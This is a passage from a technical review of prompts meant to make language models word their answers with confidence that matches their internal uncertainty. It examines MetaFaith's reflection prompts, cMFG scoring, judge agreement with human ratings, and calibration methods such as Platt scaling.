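Averaging evenly over bins limits the damage, because the answer moves from the 0.6 bin to the 0.9 bin and no longer counts towards the 0.6 bin, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a reflection prompt lowered one estimate of QwQ-32B's confidence on graduate-level questions from 0.859 to 0.730, while decisiveness barely moved, from 0.676 to 0.673. The cMFG* score rose slightly, from 0.722 to 0.729. Anyone who saw only the score might think the model had learned to word its answers better.

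Researchers can guard against this by reporting average confidence and average decisiveness next to the score. They could also keep the answers fixed and let the prompt change only how the model words them, although people wouldn't use such a prompt that way.

### Whether the judge's ratings match what readers understand

The fourth premise requires the model's wording to convey its level of confidence accurately to readers. But no readers take part in the scoring, so the score's accuracy depends on how closely the judge's interpretation of the wording matches theirs.

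*MetaFaith* ran two tests of how well the judge imitates human ratings. The first test inserted hedges into 300 short answers and compared the judge's ratings with the average probability that people attach to each hedge, taken from the same social media survey that Tian and colleagues used. The correlation was 0.665. The second used 800 texts of various lengths that people had rated for assertiveness, and the correlation was 0.680. The judge's ratings therefore account for a little under half of the variation in the human ones. Both figures are slightly inflated because *MetaFaith* tried seven judge models with several prompts and kept the combination that did best.

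The judge in the 2024 experiments may have been much worse. Yona and colleagues had rated 100 answers with added hedges and found general agreement with the survey, but when *MetaFaith* repeated the short-answer test with Yona's scoring method, the correlation was only 0.21. Yona and colleagues had stronger evidence for the judge's confidence values, which correlated at 0.97 with those from 100 examples they labelled by hand for contradictions.

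Newer judges do better on short answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* reports a correlation of 0.884 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on short hedged answers, but 0.629 on longer texts. Gemini's typical error on the short answers was still about 0.14, which is as large as many of the differences between prompts that researchers want to detect.

One of the judge's eleven examples has a rating that is too low. The claim that there is "little chance that anyone other than" a certain Peruvian novelist directed the film *Mata* is rated 0.129. A reader would take this as a strong claim that the novelist did direct it, so the rating should be nearer 0.87. The 0.129 appears to be the survey's value for "little chance", applied without regard to the rest of the sentence. The newer judge's prompt contains the same example.

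One type of reflection prompt tested in *MetaFaith* also uses the survey values, giving the model a list of 17 hedges with the survey's average for each. Several of the judge's examples have almost exactly those values, so a model that follows the list is using the judge's own scale. That is fair if the survey represents the people who will read the answers, but the model may score higher by choosing hedges that fit the scale, without knowing its own uncertainty any better.

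The list shows that hedges provide a coarse scale. People put "almost certain" at 0.92 on average, "about even" at 0.51 and "unlikely" at 0.21, and few readers would confuse those. But "probable", "probably", "likely" and "we believe" all fall between 0.68 and 0.75, so a reader learns very little from the choice among them. The list has no phrase between "probably not" at 0.25 and "about even", so nothing on it fits an answer that a model would repeat 38% of the time.

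Averages also hide disagreement among readers. Yona and colleagues plot the survey responses for each hedge as a range covering the middle half of respondents, whereas the judge returns a single number. Suppose half of all readers take "probably" to mean a probability of 0.6 and the other half take it to mean 0.8. If the model's confidence is 0.7, the gap for the average reader is zero, yet every actual reader is off by 0.1. The gap for the average reader is never larger than the average gap across readers, so a score based on the average reader is either accurate or too generous. *MetaFaith* adds that hedging varies between languages and cultures, and its own tests were all in English.

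None of this tests how people respond to a model's answers. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues, which suggests that hedged answers can reduce overreliance on a model. That is evidence that readers notice hedges, but not that they take "probably" to mean about a 70% chance. In *MetaFaith*'s human evaluation, three graduate students in language processing compared two sets of answers and judged that those from its reflection prompt conveyed uncertainty more helpfully, but the study didn't ask them how likely they thought each answer was to be true.

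The fourth premise is therefore reasonably safe for broad distinctions, such as between "almost certain" and "about even", but doubtful for finer ones. Asking for a percentage avoids part of the problem. Liu and colleagues train models to attach a number to each sentence. They then compare that number with the model's confidence, so no judge has to decide how certain the sentence sounds.

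## What ordinary requests for confidence achieve

A plain request for confidence adds a sentence to the question without telling the model how to judge its own certainty. A longer prompt that asks for reflection is worth writing only if it works better. Plain requests make models hedge more, which raises their faithfulness scores a little, but there is little evidence that models hedge specifically on the answers they are unsure of.

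### Requests for hedges

In 2024 Yona and colleagues tested five models, three from Google's Gemini family and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two sets of factual questions. PopQA includes questions about many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions contains queries from real users. When the models weren't asked to express their confidence, none of them hedged. Their cMFG scores (the usual 0 to 1 measure of faithfulness) ranged from 0.52 to 0.57, close to the 0.50 given to answers stated flatly.

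An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.70, the best result in the experiment. The same instruction barely changed the scores of Gemini Nano (0.52 to 0.51) and GPT-3.5 (0.52 to 0.53). Adding four worked examples raised GPT-4 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra to 0.53. On Natural Questions, no model scored above 0.59 with any prompt. Even in two of the best cases, how decisively the models answered was only weakly related to their confidence. They hedged some answers they gave consistently and did not hedge others they often contradicted.

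Another prompt asked the model to give a less specific answer when it was unsure of the details, such as a decade instead of a year. Scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54. Readers might well prefer a correct decade to a wrong year, but cMFG could hardly have reflected that improvement. The model is more confident in a vaguer answer because it is harder to contradict, but cMFG counts every level of confidence equally, so answers stated without hedging still score about 0.50.

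*MetaFaith* tested similar requests on 16 models, using 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Two models were hosted (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini), and the rest were open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, science, mathematics, common sense and detecting false answers, and some had no answer. Each model answered under five conditions. The last column below averages the published scores over all 16 models.

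| Condition | Text added to the question | Average cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.45 |
| Basic | If uncertain, convey this "by precisely hedging this answer" | 0.52 |
| Genuine | Hedge in line with "your GENUINE internal confidence or uncertainty" | 0.52 |
| Human | Convey confidence or uncertainty "as a human would" | 0.52 |
| Perception | Express confidence "based solely on your OWN perception" | 0.53 |

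The choice of wording made almost no difference on average, and each of the four requests gave the best average for at least one model. Results varied more between models. The basic request raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.41 to 0.53, but Tulu3-70B, an open model, only from 0.37 to 0.39. Choosing the best of the five conditions separately for each model and dataset raises the overall average to 0.57. Some of that gain is luck, because the same questions are used both to choose the best condition and to score it.

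Part of the rise from 0.45 to 0.52 probably comes from the scoring method. *MetaFaith* reports that without a request, models answered with an average decisiveness near 1.0. Such a model should score about 0.50 if all ten confidence bins contain answers, so an average of 0.37 or 0.41 suggests that some bins were empty. On one set of science questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.26 to 0.61 with the basic request. Better wording could explain a rise from 0.50 to 0.61, but the rise from 0.26 to 0.50 seems to come from more bins containing answers.

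This problem affects the comparison less on three sets of knowledge questions (PopQA, SelfAware and SimpleQA), where five of the models scored at least 0.50 without any request. The basic request raised their average from 0.54 to 0.58. Gemini gained about 0.08, while Llama 3.1 8B started at 0.60 and gained nothing. A model could also reach 0.58 by lowering the decisiveness of every answer from 1.0 to about 0.91, regardless of how sure it was of each one.

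GPT-4o-Mini hedged unevenly under the basic request, as two of its answers show. Asked who wrote the screenplay of the film *Partner*, it replied "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar". The judge rated the answer's decisiveness at 0.25 and the model's confidence was 0.10, so the hedge roughly matched its confidence, though the name was wrong. Asked who produced the film *Yuva*, it replied "A.R. Rahman" with no hedge, although its confidence was 0.40 and across repeated answers it named eight other people.

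*MetaFaith* found near-zero correlations between decisiveness and confidence for 14 of the 16 models, which suggests that the second kind of answer is common. The two exceptions are unusual because neither had completed training as a chat assistant. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, had a correlation of 0.65. Tulu3-8B had 0.40 after the first stage of its chat training, but only 0.14 after the last. *MetaFaith* credits the later stages with improving faithfulness because the best-of-five scores rose from 0.52 to 0.55. With the basic request alone, however, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.43.

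### Twelve more elaborate prompts

*MetaFaith* next added 12 strategies to the basic request, using the same five models and three sets of knowledge questions as the comparison above. The table gives the change in cMFG from the basic request alone.

| Strategy | Text added | Average change | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot with chain of thought | Four worked examples that reason about how sure to sound | +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.08 |
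| Step-by-step | Five steps, including a check of certainty and a revision | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.07 |
| Detailed instruction | A claim that the model knows its own certainty perfectly | +0.05 | 0 to +0.08 |
| Reward | A promised reward for wording that matches confidence | +0.05 | +0.04 to +0.07 |
| Filler words | Permission to use "uh" or "I guess" | +0.04 | +0.02 to +0.08 |
| Intent | An instruction to reflect on confidence before each assertion | +0.04 | +0.01 to +0.07 |
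| Metaphor | A comparison of the model to a light bulb that can dim | +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.07 |
| Sentiment | A story about a recent overconfident mistake | +0.03 | −0.01 to +0.07 |
| Few-shot | Four worked examples without the reasoning | +0.03 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Persona | An instruction to invent a suitable speaker and answer as that person | +0.02 | 0 to +0.05 |
| Two-stage | A second message that asks for a review and revision | +0.01 | −0.05 to +0.07 |
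| Personality | A "shy and bashful" character | −0.01 | −0.04 to +0.04 |

These figures are somewhat generous because, for most strategies, the researchers tried five to ten wordings and reported the one with the best average on these same models and questions. They also found that combining strategies did not help.

*MetaFaith* concludes that no strategy worked in every setting, but few-shot prompting with chain of thought raised the score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. To prepare the examples for these prompts, the researchers sampled each model's answers repeatedly to find questions on which it was certain and questions on which it was not, then rewrote the answers by hand so that the wording matched the measured confidence. Someone who has only the text of a single reply could not build such examples. In early trials, 20 examples worked about as well as four.

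Four of the strategies amount to reflection prompts. The step-by-step, two-stage and intent prompts tell the model to examine its certainty, and the detailed instruction describes the model as having "a perfect internal model of epistemic certainty". These four gained 0.036 on average, compared with 0.032 for the other eight, so appealing to self-knowledge had no clear advantage over promising a reward or allowing the model to say "uh".

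The highest average any model reached with any of the 12 strategies was 0.66, and a model could get the same score by hedging every answer equally.

### Adding methods designed for factual calibration

*MetaFaith* also combined the basic request with three methods for bringing confidence closer to accuracy, using four models and four datasets. The results are easy to misread because a method can affect the score by changing either the wording or the confidence figure.

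| Method | What it changes in the comparison | cMFG (0.51 to 0.62 without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | The confidence figure | 0.47 to 0.69 |
| Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR) | The confidence figure | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Fact-and-Reflection | The answer and its wording, and probably the repeated answers | 0.17 to 0.29 |

Temperature scaling fits a single constant on questions with known answers and uses it to raise or lower the model's confidence figures. *MetaFaith* fitted the constant on 1,000 such questions to minimize calibration error. The faithfulness score rose in 8 of the 16 cases, fell in 5 and stayed the same in 3.

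SAR replaces the agreement among repeated answers with a figure computed from token probabilities. It doesn't reword anything, so it can't make a hedge worse, although *MetaFaith* says it drastically reduces how faithfully the models express uncertainty. Empty bins may account for much of SAR's low scores.

Fact-and-Reflection is the only one of the three that works by changing the prompt. It has the model state relevant facts and reason about them before giving its confidence. The fall in the score could mean that the wording became less faithful. It could also mean that the model tends to reach the same answer when it starts from the same facts each time, which would leave the lower bins empty. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

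### Requests for a number

Most tests of requests for a numerical confidence score compare the score with accuracy instead of the model's own uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that models asked directly for a percentage mostly gave one of a few high values, and newer models still do this. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one classification dataset, and that over half of its scores were exactly 95%.

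Merdjanovska and colleagues got a finer confidence scale by weighting each possible digit of the score by its token probability. This improved the ranking of answers without extra computation, but it only works if the model's host discloses those probabilities.

Stated scores are a better guide than token probabilities for some models and tests, but not for others. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, using seven models that accept images as well as text. Their "reflection" is just a percentage that the model states for each option in a multiple-choice question. On three of the six benchmarks, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-Mini always had lower calibration error with stated scores, while the five open models had lower error with token probabilities in 13 of 15 cases.

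On those same three benchmarks, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated scores did for all seven models. On MMMU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge, stated scores did better for four open models. InternVL2.5-4B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.78 with stated scores and 0.32 with token probabilities, which is worse than guessing.

Confidence scores stated by stronger hosted models can appear well calibrated on easier material. On MMBench, a general test of image understanding, Dang and colleagues measured a calibration error of about 0.04 to 0.05 for hosted models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 0.38 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They counted any reply without a score as 50% confidence, which may have made models that didn't follow the format look worse.

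### Several guesses or several framings

A top-k request asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each, which prompts the model to consider alternatives before giving a high number. In 2023 tests by Tian and colleagues, this format greatly reduced GPT-3.5's calibration error on school science questions.

*SteerConf* (2025) asks the same question under five prompts, ranging from very cautious to very confident. In the wording given in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), the most cautious prompt tells the model to "tend to give low confidence on almost all of the answers", and the most confident one asks for the opposite. *SteerConf* then combines the average of the five stated scores with two measures of consistency, one for the scores and one for the answers, and uses the combined score to choose which prompt's answer to give as the final one.

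*DirEAG* (Xu, Zhu and Gao, 2026) compared these methods on three sets of mathematics problems, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table averages the results over the nine combinations of model and problem set.

| Method | Calls | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score | 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Top-k, five guesses | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Mean score over five framings | 5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.82 |
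| *SteerConf* | 5 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Agreement among five ordinary answers | 5 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

The top-k request did badly here mainly because of Mistral-7B, which answered 53% of one set of problems correctly with a direct request but only 7% with top-k. In some replies, it ranked a wrong number first and then derived the right one in its explanation. Without Mistral, the two requests had the same average calibration error (0.30), and top-k had the better AUROC (0.71 against 0.62). A list of guesses works better for trivia, where the model can recall candidates directly, than for problems it has to work out.

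The methods that use five calls did far better than either single request, but most of their advantage seems to come from asking five times. Agreement among five ordinary answers raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.78 without using any stated scores. Xu and colleagues also built a version of their method that ignores the stated scores and counts how often the five differently framed answers agree. Its AUROC averaged 0.82, and adding the scores brought it to 0.83. These comparisons are rough because the methods sometimes choose different final answers. *SteerConf* had the best AUROC but got fewer problems right than simple agreement did.

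The framings also show how easily a prompt can change a model's stated confidence. If a model reports lower confidence because the prompt told it to be cautious, the lower score is not evidence that it assessed its own uncertainty.

### Prompts against rescaling in medical images

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of prompts on eight open models answering questions about radiology images (VQA stands for visual question answering). The prompts included step-by-step reasoning, mentions of penalties, requests in several stages and top-k lists. Step-by-step reasoning made little or no difference, and most of the other variations on a stated score either did no better than the direct request or made calibration worse. Top-k lists were a partial exception, reducing the average calibration error of the 7 to 8 billion parameter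 models from 0.419 to 0.356 on open-ended questions.

Even a perfectly faithful report of a model's confidence could mislead a doctor, because the confidence itself can be too high. In the same study, Byun and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling each model 20 times. For Qwen3-VL-32B, this intrinsic confidence averaged 95%, but only 65% of its answers were right. A prompt that made the model report this confidence exactly would still produce reports 30 percentage points too high on average. Larger models were no better calibrated in general.

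Platt scaling, a simple correction applied after the model had answered, reduced calibration error much more than any prompt did. It uses questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts stated scores into observed accuracy. If answers given at 95% are right 60% of the time, it replaces 95% with about 60%. Calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended questions and from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as those with a yes or no answer. The method requires a set of similar questions that have already been marked, but no access to the model's internals.

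Platt scaling changes the scores without changing their order, so it can't help a reader tell which of two answers is more likely to be wrong. On the closed questions, the stated scores of three mid-sized models had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60 before and after scaling.

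## Prompts that ask for reflection and how much they add

Reflection prompts take the basic request and add either instructions for examining the model's certainty or a claim that the model can already sense it well. Across the 14 models tested in *MetaFaith*, these prompts raised the average cMFG score from 0.52 with the basic request to 0.66, a larger gain than any other prompt in the paper achieved. But a model could also score 0.66 by hedging every answer equally, and the published results don't rule this out for most models.

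### An idea from psychology

Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking. To study it, psychologists ask people to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. People have high metacognitive sensitivity if their ratings separate their right answers from their wrong ones. Sensitivity is distinct from calibration, and AUROC measures it in models. Because a person's accuracy affects their measured sensitivity, psychologists also calculate metacognitive efficiency, which corrects for accuracy.

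*MetaFaith* uses the psychological term "metacognitive sensitivity" for something different. Psychologists compare a person's confidence with the correctness of their answers, whereas the paper's faithfulness score compares the confidence of a model's wording with how consistently it answers. The prompts also describe the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity, though no one has measured it. This seems inconsistent with the paper's premise that models word their answers badly because their metacognition is weak.

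A prompt that describes an expert who always knows how sure to be could help even if the description is false. It makes the model more likely to write as such an expert would, with more hedges and more varied ones. Whether the model hedges the answers that are likely to be wrong depends on whether it has usable information about its own uncertainty, which the prompt can't supply.

### How the prompts are built

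The researchers did not write the tested prompts themselves. They used a language model to generate them, in four steps.

1. They describe a strategy in a paragraph, such as having the model reflect on its confidence before it answers.
2. They insert this description into a master prompt, which asks for ten varied system prompts that follow the strategy.
3. They give the master prompt to two generator models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produces 20 system prompts per strategy.
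4. They test each system prompt on the target model, keeping the basic request to hedge in the user prompt, and average the scores.

Averaging over many prompts strengthens this design because it shows how a typical prompt of each kind performs, rather than the one that happened to do best. In early trials, prompts written by people worked about as well as the generated ones.

The method needs no training and no extra calls. But someone using an ordinary chat window may have to paste the instructions in with the question, which could make them less effective. Most of the 12 earlier strategies that *MetaFaith* tested worked better in the system prompt than in the user prompt.

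The three strategies differ in what they give the model.

| Strategy | What the system prompt contains | Detail from a sample prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | An instruction to examine its confidence before answering | Find the source of any doubt, such as missing knowledge or an ambiguous question |
| Sensitivity claim | A statement that it senses its own confidence accurately | "a precise internal sense of how confident or uncertain you are" |
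| Sensitivity claim with hedge list | The same statement and 17 hedges with probabilities | "almost certain" is 0.9204 and "almost no chance" is 0.0651 |

Only the first strategy asks the model to do anything before it answers. The second just describes the model, and the third adds a scale for the model to use when choosing its words.

The sample prompt requires every answer to include expressions of confidence, and the strongest one on its hedge list stands for 0.92. A model that followed the prompt strictly would never sound completely certain, even about the capital of France. With all ten bins full, that change alone would raise cMFG from 0.50 to 0.57.

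### One question under five conditions

Suppose a model gives 1601 as the year of Tycho Brahe's death in 14 of 20 repeated answers. Its intrinsic confidence in that year is then 0.7.

| Condition | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| No request | He died in 1601. |
| Basic request | He died in 1601, I think. |
| Reflection | I recall that he died in Prague, but I'm less sure of the year. Final Answer: He probably died in 1601. |
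| Sensitivity claim | I'm fairly confident that he died in 1601. |
| Sensitivity claim with hedge list | It is likely that he died in 1601. |

The last answer is almost perfectly faithful, because the list puts "likely" at 0.71. But one answer isn't enough to tell whether the prompt works. Suppose the same model gives 1879 as Einstein's birth year in all 20 answers. If the prompt has made the model's wording depend on its confidence, the model should now write "almost certainly" or drop the hedge. If the model still writes "It is likely that Einstein was born in 1879", the prompt has only made it hedge more.

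### Results on 14 models

For its main experiment, *MetaFaith* used the sensitivity claim with the hedge list, which had done best in preliminary trials. The researchers tested this prompt on the same ten datasets as the plain requests and compared it with three baselines: no request, the basic request, and whichever of the five plain conditions scored best for each model on each dataset.

| Model | No request | Basic request | Best plain condition | Reflection prompt | Accuracy, basic to reflection |
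|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 50% to 52% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 45% to 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 49% to 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 46% to 47% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 32% to 28% |
| Tulu3-70B | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 49% to 50% |
| Average of all 14 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 40% to 41% |

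The reflection prompts scored higher than the basic request in 133 of the 140 combinations of model and dataset. Average gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.24 over the basic request, and from 0.03 to 0.14 over the best plain condition. The true advantage over the best plain condition is slightly larger, because part of that condition's score is luck.

The paper's headline figure is an improvement of up to 61%, which matches Tulu3-70B's rise from 0.39 to 0.63. This was the largest gain of any model, but it started from an unusually low baseline. With the basic request, Tulu3-70B scored 0.14 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and 0.13 on SciQ, a set of science questions. Both scores are below 0.20, the lowest possible score when all ten bins contain answers, so they must be partly due to empty bins. Without those two datasets, the model's average rises from 0.46 to 0.64, a 41% improvement.

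The same problem is clearer with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its score on HaluEval, where the model judges whether a proposed answer contains a hallucination, rose from 0.00 to 0.68, which accounts for over half of its average gain. Without HaluEval, Gemini averaged 0.65 with the reflection prompts and 0.67 with the best plain conditions. GPT-4o-Mini's basic score on HaluEval was 0.10, which is what a model would get for a perfect match in one bin if the other nine were empty and counted as zero.

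A reflection prompt could fill empty bins without improving the wording of any answer. The repeated answers are generated with the same prompt, so they also contain more hedges. If the judge marks some of them as unclear, measured confidence falls from 1.0 into bins that used to be empty.

The three sets of knowledge questions (PopQA, SelfAware and SimpleQA) give a cleaner comparison, because empty bins matter less there. These averages cover the five models that were also in the test of 12 strategies.

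| Prompt | Average cMFG on knowledge questions |
|---|---|
| No request | 0.54 |
| Basic request | 0.58 |
| Best plain condition for each model and dataset | 0.62 |
| Few-shot with chain of thought, the best of the 12 strategies | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity claim with hedge list | 0.69 |

On these questions, the reflection prompts gained 0.11 over the basic request, nearly twice as much as the best of the 12 strategies. For Gemini, the one-sentence "genuine" request did just as well, scoring 0.72, 0.71 and 0.72 on the three datasets, against 0.70, 0.72 and 0.69 for the reflection prompts. The other hosted model, GPT-4o-Mini, benefited much more from the long system prompts used for reflection, averaging 0.71 with them and 0.58 with the one-sentence request.

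Compared with the basic request, accuracy rose by up to 8 percentage points for nine of the 14 models, stayed the same for GPT-4o-Mini and fell by 3 or 4 points for the other four. *MetaFaith* concludes that the prompts largely preserve accuracy, which is fair on average but not for every model.

Some of the increases in accuracy may come from how answers are graded. The judge counts an answer as correct if it contains any of the accepted answers, so "probably Rob Reiner, possibly Mani Ratnam" would get credit if either name was right. A prompt that encourages models to mention alternatives could therefore raise accuracy even if the model is no better at identifying the right one.

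### What the averages can show

The 14 models averaged between 0.63 and 0.69 with the reflection prompts, below the 0.71 a model would score by writing "probably" in every answer if all the bins were full.

The models may not have hedged uniformly, because wording that follows confidence closely but always sounds too sure could earn the same score. Rank correlation could distinguish the two cases, but *MetaFaith* reports it only for the plain requests, not for its own prompts. Average decisiveness at each level of confidence would also distinguish them, and the researchers must have had the data to calculate both.

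Two results do suggest that the wording carries real information. With the reflection prompts, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 on MMLU and 0.79 on SciQ, up from 0.60 and 0.64 with the basic request. Hedging every answer equally scores at most about 0.75 when confidence is spread evenly over the bins, and counting empty bins as zero could only lower that figure. The model probably hedged more on the multiple-choice questions where its answers varied. The other 138 results are all 0.75 or lower.

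### Which part of the prompt helps

*MetaFaith* also tested the parts of its prompt separately, running each strategy on PopQA with four models, along with an ablated version that kept the hedge list but removed every mention of self-awareness. The table gives the scores for prompts that GPT-4o generated. Claude's prompts scored within 0.02 of these, except that its reflection prompts did 0.04 worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

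| Prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-Mini | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic request | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Hedge list alone | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Reflection | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity claim alone | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity claim with hedge list | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

For GPT-4o-Mini, the hedge list alone added 0.12 to the basic score and the sensitivity claim alone added 0.15. Together they added 0.18, less than the 0.27 expected if they worked independently. The hedge list, which doesn't mention self-awareness, therefore produces two thirds of the full gain on its own. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding the list to the claim didn't improve the score.

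The drop from the last row to the hedge-only row is 0.03 to 0.07 in this table. *MetaFaith* concludes from this drop that the metacognitive framing is crucial, but that is too strong, because the framing contributes less than half of the improvement once the list is present. The effects of the framing and the list overlap, which suggests that they mostly do the same thing. The simplest explanation is that both make the models hedge more.

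Explicit reflection did no better than the bare claim of self-awareness, with a difference of at most 0.01 for every model in the table. If the benefit came from the model working through its reasons for doubt, the prompts that require this should do better. However, the researchers limited each reply to 250 tokens, which may have been too short for an advantage to appear.

The hedge list also uses the same scale as the judge's examples, which could explain part of the list's benefit. But the shared scale can't explain why the reflection and sensitivity prompts also improve results, because they contain no list. Both prompts also beat the hedge list alone for every model here.

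### Missing controls and unexplained variation

The most useful comparison would be with a prompt that makes a model hedge everything moderately and doesn't mention self-knowledge. If that prompt also scored 0.72 for GPT-4o-Mini, there would be no reason to think the sensitivity claim does more than cause this kind of hedging.

Of the 12 strategies, the "shy and bashful" personality is the closest to this. On PopQA it scored 0.54 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-4o-Mini, slightly below the basic request. This is weak evidence against the idea that any push towards hedging raises the score. But the shy model may have hedged too much, since a uniform decisiveness of 0.05 would score 0.55, the same as a uniform decisiveness of 0.95.

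*MetaFaith* also claims that any prompt with metacognitive framing is highly effective, whatever its wording. Its earlier experiments contradict this. Three of the 12 strategies (detailed instruction, step-by-step and intent) contain much the same ideas, and on PopQA they scored 0.64 to 0.66 for GPT-4o-Mini and 0.60 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 70B. The later prompts for reflection and sensitivity scored 0.70 to 0.73 for the same models. The wording must therefore matter in some way that the paper doesn't identify.

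The same strategy can also get different scores in different parts of the paper. With the sensitivity claim and hedge list, Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.68 on PopQA in the main results, but 0.72 and 0.74 (one for each generator) in the comparison of strategies. The reported standard error is at most 0.01, but it covers only variation between prompts. The discrepancy of about 0.05 is nearly as large as the effect attributed to metacognitive framing in the ablation.

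In their 2026 training experiments, Liu and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with six different system prompts and had it state its confidence in numbers. The average score on the revised measure, cMFG*, was 0.65 when the prompt asked how certain the model was of each sentence, and 0.68 when it also claimed that the model had privileged access to its own confidence. Labels for five ranges of the scale, such as "low certainty" for 0.31 to 0.50, raised the score to 0.72, but a wordier set of labels brought it back to 0.66. The claim of privileged access again had a small positive effect, no larger than that of rewording the scale.

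### What the annotators preferred

*MetaFaith* reports that human judges preferred answers from the reflection prompts to those from the basic request, with a win rate of 83% counting only outright wins.

The study used ten questions from each of four datasets, covering trivia, science, academic subjects and mathematics. Three models answered each question, giving 120 items. For each item, three graduate students in language processing saw three answers produced with the basic request and three produced with a reflection prompt, in random order and without labels. They chose the set that conveyed the model's uncertainty in a more helpful, reliable and informative way, or declared a tie. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

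Showing annotators three answers at once was sensible because they could notice when a model contradicted itself and check whether it had hedged. But three answers are a weak guide to a model's confidence, and the annotators had no other measure of it. A model evenly split between two answers gives the same one all three times in a quarter of cases, and would then look consistent.

The result is good evidence that people who read many model outputs prefer the new wording to the old. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because they might also have preferred a model that hedged every answer to one that hardly hedged at all. The study didn't compare the new wording with a model that always hedged or with the best plain condition.

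### Reflecting on each possible answer

A different kind of reflection prompt makes the model assess every option before it gives any confidence score. *A Calibrated Reflection Approach for Enhancing Confidence Estimation in LLMs* (Bodhwani, Ling and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Amazon for rating conversations on a scale. For each possible rating, the model writes an initial assessment, looks for errors in its reasoning, writes a final assessment and states the probability that the rating is correct. It does all this in one call, and the rating with the highest probability becomes its answer.

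The researchers wanted the scores to predict whether the ratings were right, so they measured factual calibration and discrimination instead of faithfulness. One test used 314 private conversations that contractors had rated on eight qualities, such as coherence and factual accuracy.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability for every rating | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| With reflection added | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
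| With reflection and a distance correction | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Reflection made the scores better at separating right ratings from wrong ones, raising AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70, but it also nearly doubled the calibration error. The prompt would have helped a user decide which ratings to check, but anyone who took the percentages literally would have been worse off.

The distance correction is a calculation applied to the model's stated probabilities. It gives the chosen rating full weight, ratings one step away half weight, those two steps away a third, and so on. If *E* is the chosen rating and Cᵢ is the stated probability of rating *i*, the corrected confidence is:

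Σ Cᵢ × 1 / (1 + |i − E|), divided by Σ Cᵢ

Suppose a model chooses 4 on a five-point scale with a probability of 0.6, and assigns 0.3 to 3 and 0.1 to 5. Its corrected confidence is 0.6 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80. If the 0.3 had gone to 1 instead of 3, the result would be about 0.73, because 1 is much further from 4.

In both cases, the corrected figure is higher than the original 0.6. The formula keeps all of the chosen rating's probability and adds part of what the other ratings received, so it always raises the figure when the probabilities add up to 1 and other ratings received some. The correction's success therefore suggests that reflection had made the model's confidence too low. Underconfidence would be unusual for a language model, and it may come from having the model look for faults in every option.

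The benefit of reflection also depended on the format. When the model stated only one score for its answer, reflection gave an AUROC of 0.69, hardly better than the 0.67 from ordinary step-by-step reasoning. ECE was low for both, at 0.08 and 0.09, but Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this partly to scores clustering in a narrow range on a dataset where some ratings were much more common than others.

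The paper's strongest result for reflection comes from a set of 13,600 factual statements, half of them true. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Directly stated confidence scored 0.70 and reflection scored 0.89, close to the 0.91 of a trained probe, which is impressive for a black-box method. But the prompt lets the model reason about whether the statement is true, so the improvement may come from better judgments about the facts instead of better access to its own uncertainty.

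### Reflection prompts on newer models

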